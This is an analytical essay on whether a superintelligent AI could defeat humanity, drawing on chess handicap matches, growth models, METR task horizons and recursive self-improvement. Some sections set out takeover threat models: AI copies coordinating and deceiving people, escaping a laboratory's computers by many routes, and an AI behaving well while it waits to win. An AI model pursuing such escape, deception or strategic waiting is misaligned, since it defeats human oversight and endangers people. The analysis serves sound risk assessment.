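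The cost of slow experiments is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two of thinking and eight of trials. If *p* is the share of the time that goes on thinking, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people do, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is 0.2. An AI that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 8.2 years, and one that thinks infinitely fast finishes in eight, only 0.2 years sooner.

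The weak point in this calculation is that it treats the eight years as fixed. A better thinker might choose drugs that fail less often, or find a way to run several trials at once. Amodei himself expects AI to fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, because he thinks intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around most obstacles other than physics. So his list does little to weaken premise 3, and he didn't write it to do so. He was also mainly describing AI that works within the rules. A misaligned AI would not wait for regulatory approval, although it would have to avoid getting caught.

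*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts more weight on physical limits. Any AI would need a source of energy, and its heat engines would have the same maximum efficiency as ours. If someone asked it for a fusion power plant, it would start from the known ways to confine hot gas, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments, much as human engineers do, but more efficiently. It would not produce a perfect design immediately. That seems right, but an AI doesn't need new physics to beat people. The modern army in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison would destroy a cavalry regiment of 1825 with shells that follow Newton's laws, which people already knew in 1825.

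A different objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, is that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence itself. Human brains have barely changed in thousands of years, but technology has enormously increased human power. They conclude that people can limit the danger from a very intelligent system by limiting what it can access.

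Intelligence and power are worth distinguishing, since the people who run most countries don't seem to be the most intelligent people in them. Intelligence can still lead to power, though. Companies give an AI system access to money, code and customers because it is capable, and a capable system is better placed to get access that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a sound argument for keeping power away from AI, but it is harder to say whether people will do so.

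### What a missing queen is worth

Games let us measure returns to intelligence directly. Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task that leave little room to improve on human performance. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and others are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. Tic-tac-toe is the easy kind, because a careful child who has learned the right replies can draw even against a superintelligence. Betting on a fair roulette wheel is the hard kind.

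Chess leaves far more room. Players have Elo ratings, and if your opponent's rating is *D* points above yours, your expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. The blogger titotal, who wrote about the falling apple, has a rating of about 1100. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* he estimates his chance of beating Stockfish from an equal start at 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points. He thinks even that is too generous, and that his best hope would be to stumble on a bug. (Chess has a ceiling of its own. According to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026), the vast majority of games between engines end in draws, so still more skill would not help much against a nearly perfect opponent.)

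He then removed one of Stockfish's rooks. After about twenty games he drew one, and after about thirty more he won. The forum essay on superintelligence predicted that a larger handicap would reverse the result completely. AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind announced in 2017, has an estimated rating of 3500, and a pawn is worth about 200 points. A missing queen should therefore lower its rating to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it. By the rating formula, AlphaZero would score about one point in 300 games against the grandmaster.

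Leela Chess Zero, a free engine based on the same ideas, has since played many games of this kind. In March 2024 it played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights and lost the match, with two wins, two draws and six defeats. Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess engines, reports that Navara had set himself five simple rules, including to exchange queens when possible, keep the position quiet and watch his clock. In December 2024 Leela played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, with the same handicap. This time it won six games, drew seven and lost one. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to a new network that volunteers had trained for games with a missing piece. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, and against perfect replies the side without a knight probably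 loses whatever it does. The new network avoids exchanges and sets problems that people tend to get wrong. The difference between two short matches against different opponents could owe a lot to luck, but later results also suggest that Leela improved.

How long the human has to think also matters. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, has posted many of their scores on a chess forum. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) gives the fast result at rook odds, where Leela starts without a rook. Blass discusses the knight games with Kaufman in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), and Restrepo quotes Kaufman's account of a match at queen odds in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025). The slow rook games come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means that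 the human had three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela starts without | Fast games | Slow games |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two, lost 8.5–0.5 (3 min + 2 s) | Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, won 4.5–3.5 (60 min + 30 s) |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura lost 9.5–4.5 (3 min + 2 s) | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 won 5 games, drew 8 and lost 18 (90 min + 30 s) |
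| Its queen | Jaan Ehlvest, once world number five, lost 3–1 (3 min) | None known |

Caruana is much stronger than Benjamin and faced Leela in the same week, so the different time limits probably explain most of the difference between their results. Nakamura also lost a match at knight odds by 14 to 2, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine*, and was surprised that an extra rook didn't help him more. Leela took only a second or two per move, even in the slow games. After the first day against Benjamin, its operators raised its thinking time from about one second to one and a half, and it won one and drew four of the remaining five games. Kaufman allows that this could be a coincidence.

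The Leela project's figures put the rook-odds bot's performance at about 2900 in fast games and 2300 in slow ones. The project estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2400 would have an even match at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. These figures are rough, and many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

The forum essay's arithmetic works well for slow chess. If a rook is worth five pawns, the usual textbook value, losing one should bring a 3500 engine down to 2500, close to the project's figure of 2400. The same arithmetic fails badly in fast chess, as it did for Ehlvest, who was rated 2532. In March 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over thirty games against a bot that had given up its queen for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges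 on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast-chess players, scored more than half, with 20 to 14. Even with so much extra material, people needed more than seventy moves on average to beat the bot.

Kaufman is sure that the bot would do noticeably worse with each extra minute on the clock. The project values a queen at about twice a rook, so a 2500 grandmaster with an hour and a half would very probably beat Leela playing without a queen. AlphaZero, which nobody trained for games without a queen, might do worse still. The essay's general point still holds, but the result depends heavily on how fast the game is and whether the engine has trained for it.

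### From the chessboard to a conflict

*Limits of and to (artificial) Intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, lists some assumptions that its writer thinks lie behind fears of AI, though it calls the list a bit of a straw man. One is that being smarter by any margin is enough to win. The essay says this is true in chess, where nothing is hidden or random, but not in life. The handicap games show that it isn't true even in chess, because an engine far better than any human can still lose if it starts far enough behind.

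An extra rook gave the human players in Jerusalem a winning position, but they had to play almost perfectly for hours to keep it. Everyone who beat the rook-odds bot played with at least 97% accuracy, as Stockfish measured it, and some players lost despite an accuracy of 90% or more.

Humanity's equivalent of extra chess pieces is its power stations, factories, armies and laws. If the chess results are any guide, these would help much more in a conflict lasting years than in one lasting a day, which is one reason people argue so much about how quickly AI could improve itself. Practice would matter too. The Leela bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, and Kaufman chose their openings partly by what had worked against people. No AI could rehearse a war with humanity a million times, but it could practise some parts of one, such as breaking into computers.

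The comparison with chess leaves out options on both sides. A chess player has to move when it's his turn, but an AI that would lose a conflict today could behave well and wait. People, unlike chess players, can examine their opponent's workings, take away its access or have another AI watch it. A comment on the forum essay suggests that richer games leave more room for skill, so a superintelligence's advantage should grow from tic-tac-toe to chess to Go to the real world. That may be right, but the real world also has more luck, more hidden information and more waiting for results, and making a game more complex doesn't give skill a larger role if chance still decides the outcome.

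The chess evidence counts strongly against the claim that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. It barely changes how likely the weaker claim is, because nobody knows how large an advantage humanity would start with.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Critics often ask how exactly an AI would win. Yudkowsky has a general answer, which he calls *Vingean uncertainty* after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much smarter than himself. It goes roughly like this:

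1. If you could predict every move a much better player would make, you could play as well as they do.
2. You can't play that well, so you can't predict all their moves.
3. But you know what they are trying to achieve, and that they are better at it than their opponent.
4. So you can predict that they will win.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the conclusion also requires that the better player start from a position they can win. Someone who knew only that Leela was trying to win and was much stronger than Navara would have predicted the wrong result. We can look up how chess engines have done at each handicap, but we have no such records for AI and humanity.

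Vingean uncertainty does support the claim that our failure to think of a winning plan is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose we have an 80% chance of failing to think of a plan if one exists, and are certain to fail if none exists. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, so someone who thought it 50% likely that a plan exists should lower that to about 44% after failing to think of one, not to 5%. The failure also gives her no reason to raise her estimate, though people sometimes talk as if an AI's plans were more likely to work because we can't imagine them.

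Expertium's *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* collects feats that most of us would have called impossible if nobody had done them. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, correctly named Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender using only a telephone. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, which Expertium presents as a reason to doubt that it would be safe to lock a superintelligence in a box and talk to it by text.

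These examples should make us distrust our sense of what is impossible. But they are the most impressive cases from billions of people, and the list leaves out Rainbolt's wrong guesses and the robbers who didn't surrender. Guzmán's case is the most relevant, but he had more than intelligence. When he went to prison, he already had money, lawyers and armed men outside, and an AI confined from its first day would have none of these. The example does apply to an AI that has been doing business on the internet for a year before anyone tries to confine it.

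### Winning by numbers

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could overpower humanity through their numbers, even without superhuman intelligence. He supposes only that somebody builds an AI about as capable as a skilled human. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, and Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies had goals that conflicted with ours, they could work together, earn money, buy more computers and recruit human helpers.

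Most of the critics' objections about diminishing returns to intelligence don't apply to an argument based on the number of AIs. Even if an intelligence twice as great as ours were no more useful than our own, several hundred million tireless AI engineers would still be a formidable opponent.

One weakness of the argument is that the copies would run in data centres that belong to people, who could notice what was happening and cut the power. Another is that they couldn't do physical work themselves, and even a hundred million of them would have to wait for a laboratory experiment to finish. Karnofsky replies that they could get hold of computers in places people don't control, and pay or deceive people into doing physical work. That seems possible, but it would depend on how soon anyone noticed.

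It also matters whether the copies would act together. Human conspiracies often fail because somebody talks. Copies of one model would probably share the same goals, which makes betrayal less likely. But because the copies are alike, researchers who find a fault in one learn something about all the others. If a company catches a single copy trying to escape, it has reason to suspect several hundred million. It would then have to act on that suspicion, which might mean shutting down its most profitable product.

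### When "it would find a way" is an argument

Discussions of safeguards often end when somebody objects that a superintelligence would find a way around them. Sometimes the objection is reasonable. If a hospital protects its records with passwords, a superintelligence with internet access would very probably get in. Human hackers regularly break into such systems, there are several ways to do it, and the AI would be better at it than they are.

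Having several ways matters a great deal. Suppose an AI has twenty separate routes out of a laboratory's computers, each with a 10% chance of working. If the routes are independent and it can try them all, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

This is the best defence of the phrase. Showing that one route is difficult barely lowers the total chance of success. But the calculation assumes that the routes fail independently and that a failed attempt doesn't get the AI caught. If every route requires the AI to copy itself to an outside computer, and it has only a 30% chance of doing that unnoticed, the total can't be more than 30%, however many routes there are. A good safeguard therefore blocks a step that all the routes need.

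In other cases people use the phrase without considering the safeguard. Suppose someone proposes running an AI on a computer with no network connection, then also letting it answer only yes or no, and then also destroying the computer after one answer. If the reply is the same each time, it doesn't depend on the proposals. The person replying is now defining a superintelligence as something that safeguards fail against, which is near-omnipotence again. Kovarik and colleagues at least state this assumption openly when they require their model to give the agent some way around its restrictions. In ordinary arguments, people often make it without noticing.

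One way to tell the two uses apart is to ask which safeguard would hold. Someone who answers "none that would leave the AI useful" has made a substantial claim that others can test by looking for a counterexample. But a person isn't reasoning about safeguards if they can't describe any that would hold, even one that would make the AI useless.

### Where the limits lie

Critics say "there are limits", and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. They deny only that these obstacles will happen to stop AI near the human level. They argue that computers are free of some of the constraints on biological brains, and that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees even though animal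 intelligence isn't a single quantity either.

They are right that the human level isn't special in general. It would be strange if evolution had stopped at exactly the point where more intelligence became useless. The chimpanzee comparison supports them less than it seems, because much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from knowledge people have accumulated over thousands of years. A lone human without that knowledge would be no match for a group of chimpanzees. In the comments under his essay, Wulfsohn also suggests that a human mind might be able to understand anything a superintelligence could, given enough time, whereas no chimpanzee will ever understand algebra. He still thinks intelligence much greater than ours is possible. If he is right about understanding, people could at least check a superintelligence's plans, though perhaps too slowly.

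A limit counts against premise 3 only if it lies below what an AI would need to defeat people. The speed of light is a real limit on superintelligence, but it doesn't protect anyone. In tic-tac-toe, a careful child can already reach the limit. For persuasion, the limit evidently lies above the level of professional canvassers, given the results on charity donations. Saying "there are limits" without saying roughly where they lie is no more informative than saying "it would find a way".

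The Leela chess project can give the rating at which a human has an even chance against its engine, for a particular handicap and time control. That rating applies only to one engine at one date. A new network changed the results at knight odds within nine months, and according to a post quoted by Ajedrecista (2025), people on the Leela team expect to beat top players at rook odds in slow chess one day, though not yet. Researchers could run similar trials of AI agents in computer security, giving the defenders more and more advantages until the defenders win half the time, and repeating the trials with each new model.

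Some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. titotal assumes he would beat Stockfish if it had only its king and three pawns, and he would probably beat any future engine with the same handicap. An AI might be in a similar position if it runs on a single computer, has no network connection or money, and can be switched off by its operators at any moment. But it would also be much less useful than an AI with internet access, so companies that want to sell its services have a strong incentive to remove some of these restrictions.

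## Extrapolating the growth of AI capability

Nobody knows how far AI will get ahead of people, or how soon. Forecasters usually estimate both by plotting some measure of AI capability over the past few years and extending the curve. Several curves often fit the same data, so the forecast depends on which one they choose.

### Four curves that start alike

Suppose some quantity is 100 this year and 120 next year. At least four kinds of growth would produce those two figures.

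| Growth | Rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the same amount each year | 100 | 120 | 140 | 200 | 300 |
| Exponential | Adds the same percentage each year | 100 | 120 | 144 | 249 | 619 |
| Hyperbolic | Adds a higher percentage the larger it gets | 100 | 120 | 150 | 600 | Infinite at year 6 |
| Logistic | Starts out almost exponential, then levels off at a ceiling (here 400) | 100 | 120 | 142 | 216 | 322 |

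A quantity *x* grows at a rate dx/dt of *c* on the linear curve, *rx* on the exponential, *rx*² on the hyperbolic and *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*) on the logistic, where *c* and *r* are constants and *K* is the ceiling. An exponential curve always takes the same time to double. On the hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes three years, infinitely many doublings fit into six years.

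By year 2 the curves have reached between 140 and 150, too close to tell apart if measurements are off by 5%, but by year 5 the highest is three times the lowest. A longer record would soon make it possible to distinguish hyperbolic growth from exponential. It would help less with logistic growth, which looks exponential until it nears its ceiling. A good exponential fit is therefore little evidence of when the growth will stop.

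### A doomsday in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbolic curve to them:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, when the population would be infinite. According to Time, von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. But the curve typically missed the population estimates by only about 7%, and he had an explanation for its shape. Animals in a crowded place compete for food, which slows their growth as their numbers rise, but people can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population might find better ways to feed itself and grow faster. He and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same equation and the population figures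 available to him to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The forecast did very well for decades. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday, the population was still slightly above the curve. The equation gives about 5.6 billion for that year. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, while the actual population was about 7.8 billion, and for October 2026 it gives more than a trillion.

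Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to a break in the feedback loop behind the curve. More people invented more technology, and more technology supported more people, until population growth slowed in the 1960s and more technology no longer led to more people. Examining the fit more closely would not have revealed this in advance. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* fits the same history reasonably well with a doomsday around 2100, and *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* does so with a ceiling on population and no doomsday. Choosing between them in 1960 would have required knowing whether people would keep having as many children as they grew richer, which the curve could not show.

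Alexander thinks AI might restart the loop, because it could turn money directly into researchers. People who expect an intelligence explosion have roughly this in mind.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad uses the population forecast as a warning. The intelligence explosion he disputes would need a sustained period of accelerating growth, and exponential growth would often be too slow. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and still takes 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years. Most defenders of the explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

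Bostrom's model starts from a simple equation:

growth of intelligence = design effort / difficulty of the next improvement

If the AI does the design work, the effort put into improving it rises in proportion to its intelligence. If the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom also has to assume that each improvement makes the next one easier. In support, he supposes that computer systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad points out that the research effort needed to keep chips improving at their usual rate increased eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

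David Chalmers defended a similar claim, that gains in intelligence always bring at least proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, but helped invent the computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of a field, when discoveries are easiest. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

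Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that the growth claim is extraordinary, and he gives four more.

*Good ideas become harder to find.* In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, which leaves the harder ones even for a better fisherman.

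*One slow step can delay a whole process*, as trials do in drug development. If AI can't speed up steps that take a tenth of the total time, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

*Resources and physics limit growth.* Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and chips overheat if engineers push too much power through them.

*Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.* The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than they were in 1972, which Thorstad finds hard to believe. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance.

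The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong, and it undermines Bostrom's assumption of falling difficulty. The evidence that improvement is linear is much weaker, because whether it looks linear depends on the scale. A chess player who gains 400 Elo points multiplies her odds against the same opponent by ten. So if an engine gains the same number of points every year, its rating grows linearly but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Nobody has shown whether ratings or odds are the proper measure of intelligence, and people who argue about the shape of the curve often don't say which measure they are using.

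### The reply from growth economics

Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jaime Sevilla, of the research institute Epoch AI, objected that growth can be hyperbolic even if ideas get much harder to find. He cited Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, who define explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. (They are the same Erdil and Besiroglu who later called the case for AI doom untestable.)

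Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument starts from what happens if everything used in production doubles, including workers, machines and research. Even without new technology, twice as many workers and machines could run a second copy of every factory and produce twice as much. More research also raises productivity, though with diminishing returns. An estimate they take from the American economy implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Today, spending the extra output can't increase the number of workers in proportion, because people take twenty years to grow up and parents decide how many children to have. If AI could do the work, the extra output could buy more AI, which would increase output further, and growth would keep accelerating.

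The argument doesn't need the second copy of each factory to be as productive as the first. Suppose that doubling the workers and machines multiplies output by 2^β. The condition for hyperbolic growth is then

β + 0.32 > 1

which holds for any β above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu also answer the point about physical limits. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold, and built-up land a hundredfold, before sunlight and habitable land ran out. Limits that distant would allow a long period of very fast growth. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against much confidence in that figure, because it takes economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

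The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that the figure of 0.32 describes human researchers at today's scale, and would probably fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied. It also argues that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria can use its profits to make pizza more cheaply, but eventually people get sick of pizza and want hamburgers, and knowing how to make pizza doesn't help much with hamburgers. Finally, people have to want what the machines produce, and even a rich man who owns dozens of cars has only 24 hours a day to drive them.

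The objection about 0.32 is good, because the model takes a number measured over a modest range and applies it across many orders of magnitude. But it doesn't settle the matter, because even a small return to research is enough if β is close to 1. The objections about pizza and cars are good reasons to doubt that world output will grow by 30% a year, but they have less to do with AI capability. An AI company can keep buying chips and running experiments after people have all the pizza and cars they want. The essay itself predicts an intelligence explosion, and questions only whether sustained growth in output will ever be so fast.

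Thorstad replied to Sevilla that his own paper was about intelligence, not the economy, and that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He also distinguished *accelerated* growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. China's economy grew by 10% a year in the 2000s, very fast but still exponential. Matthew Barnett answered that intelligence and the economy are hard to separate, since economists generally think new technology is the main cause of long-run growth.

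Erdil and Besiroglu have shown that growth won't necessarily slow down just because ideas get harder to find. This answers an argument against an intelligence explosion but doesn't give much reason to expect one. Harris adds that even a tenfold acceleration of the economy would not mean that AI could overpower people, which premise 3 of the case for catastrophe requires.

### Who sets the prior

Thorstad's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from the rule for updating odds, since he calls a claim extraordinary when its prior probability is low. His opponents can accept the principle and still dispute the prior. If two people see the same evidence for an intelligence explosion, with a likelihood ratio of 10, one who started at 1% ends at about 9%, and one who started at 20% ends at about 71%.

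Thorstad's prior is low because hardly anything has ever grown hyperbolically for long. Sevilla finds another acceleration less surprising because world economic growth has sped up enormously since the Stone Age. A commenter called RobertM argues that humans must be close to the least intelligent creatures that could design something smarter than themselves, so much greater intelligence is probably possible.

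These priors are partly for different claims. "AI will make research several times faster" should have a much higher prior than "the intelligence of AI will grow a thousandfold in 18 months". Thorstad's arguments are strong against the second claim, but someone who accepts them can still think AI will quite likely speed up research.

Thorstad lists the low prior as a reason for doubt alongside two others: ideas get harder to find, and growth runs into bottlenecks. If the prior is low because of those two facts, listing it separately counts the same evidence twice and makes the case for doubt look somewhat stronger than it is.

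RobertM also asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of an actual intelligence explosion. Thorstad partly answers this in the paper, where he invites his opponents to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and says that nobody has done so. He also wants a reason to think that the growth will last.

### METR's task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has since produced a candidate. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's *task horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. In February 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours. The model may finish them much sooner.

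Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so we can ask when one will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

In January 2026 METR published three doubling times, each for a different stretch of the data.

| Data from | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 on | 89 days | About 340 days | January 2027 |
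| 2023 on | 131 days | About 500 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 on | 196 days | About 750 days | February 2028 |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast by more than a year, but an error in the starting horizon matters much less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons for recent models by up to 20%. If the 12-hour starting horizon were too high by that much, the forecast date would be later by about a third of a doubling time, or one to two months.

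METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. An increase from 12 hours to 16 is only 0.4 of a doubling, so nearly all of the extrapolation is in a range that METR can't yet measure well. The newest high value, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, is "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. That lower bound is compatible with all three doubling times. METR doesn't regard its June measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, and it has published no task horizon for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

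Doubling times in METR's data have become shorter. This could mean that growth is hyperbolic, with doubling times that keep shrinking, or that it switched once from one exponential to a faster one, for example because companies found a better way to train models. Thorstad calls the first accelerating growth and the second accelerated growth. METR's data don't yet cover enough years to tell which is happening.

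Thorstad asked for a measure that grows exponentially, and the horizon is one, at least for the kinds of task METR uses. He also asked for a reason to think the growth will last, which the horizon doesn't provide. Extending the table assumes that whatever drives the growth will continue. To judge that, we have to look at the causes, as with von Foerster's curve.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

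Companies have been adding chips and researchers very quickly, which could explain the growth in task horizons without any self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much AI would have to contribute before progress kept accelerating without those additions. They describe a loop with three links. Research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power, and more capable models do more research. The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

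(research → algorithms) × (algorithms → capability) × (capability → research) > 1

The link from research to algorithms already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If the product is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but the acceleration fades unless people keep adding chips or researchers. On this model, an intelligence explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

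Cunningham and colleagues then estimate each link. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the link from research to algorithms at 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and set the link from algorithms to capability at about 6.5. For the product of the three links to reach the threshold of 1, the link from capability to research must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much faster engineers say they work. The product is therefore about 0.6. They add that the figure seems to have been rising, so it could pass the threshold fairly soon.

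The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. One estimate the paper cites is that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. The link from research to algorithms would then be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort were growing ninefold each year and algorithms only threefold, the threshold would be about 31%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

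The 9% estimate is also shaky because it depends on people's reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four times. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic introduced its coding agent. Each engineer now adds about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, particularly once code is easy to produce.

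Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. It is closer to what we want to know than lines of code, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The writer Ramez Naam is sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

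Some evidence only shows how much companies use AI. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August. The researchers presumably find the agents useful, but the chart doesn't measure how much they have discovered with them.

METR has run a more direct test, described by The Decoder. Volunteers had competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to spend on improving it. They made only small contributions. This is evidence against strong self-improvement by those models, though further gains are hard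 to find in a program that people have already improved dozens of times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot, which can fill many baskets and still leave the fruit at the top of the tree. An agent may similarly make many easy improvements but miss the harder ones.

If AI can improve only part of the work of developing AI, progress will speed up and then slow down. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it cuts that cost to nothing, the total falls only from $100 million to $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. They also think AI could improve very quickly at things that are easy to check, such as making code run faster,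 and much more slowly at the rest of what people do. In that case, AI could rapidly become far better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at running a company or winning a war.

We can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether AI self-improvement is sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a measure of whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, similar to the reproduction number of a disease. A disease that each patient passes to 1.1 others on average spreads slowly at first, but it is already an epidemic. In the same way, self-amplifying progress could begin before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress could also be very fast without self-amplification, because companies were buying more chips.

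### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* is a dated long-horizon forecast, so people can grade it. Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, including Scott Alexander, who also wrote about von Foerster, published it in April 2025. They extended trends in computing power and task horizons to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. They then estimated how much such an AI would speed up further research. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year.

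In 2025 titotal published a long critique of the model behind these dates. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the task horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* days, all the later ones together with it take

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*D*

so the horizon becomes infinite after 10*D* days. With a first doubling of 131 days, that is about 3.6 years, whether the horizon starts at 12 hours or 12 seconds. titotal objected that a model whose answer hardly depends on how capable AI is today must be getting its answer from the assumed shape of the curve. He also argued that this curve fitted METR's past data poorly.

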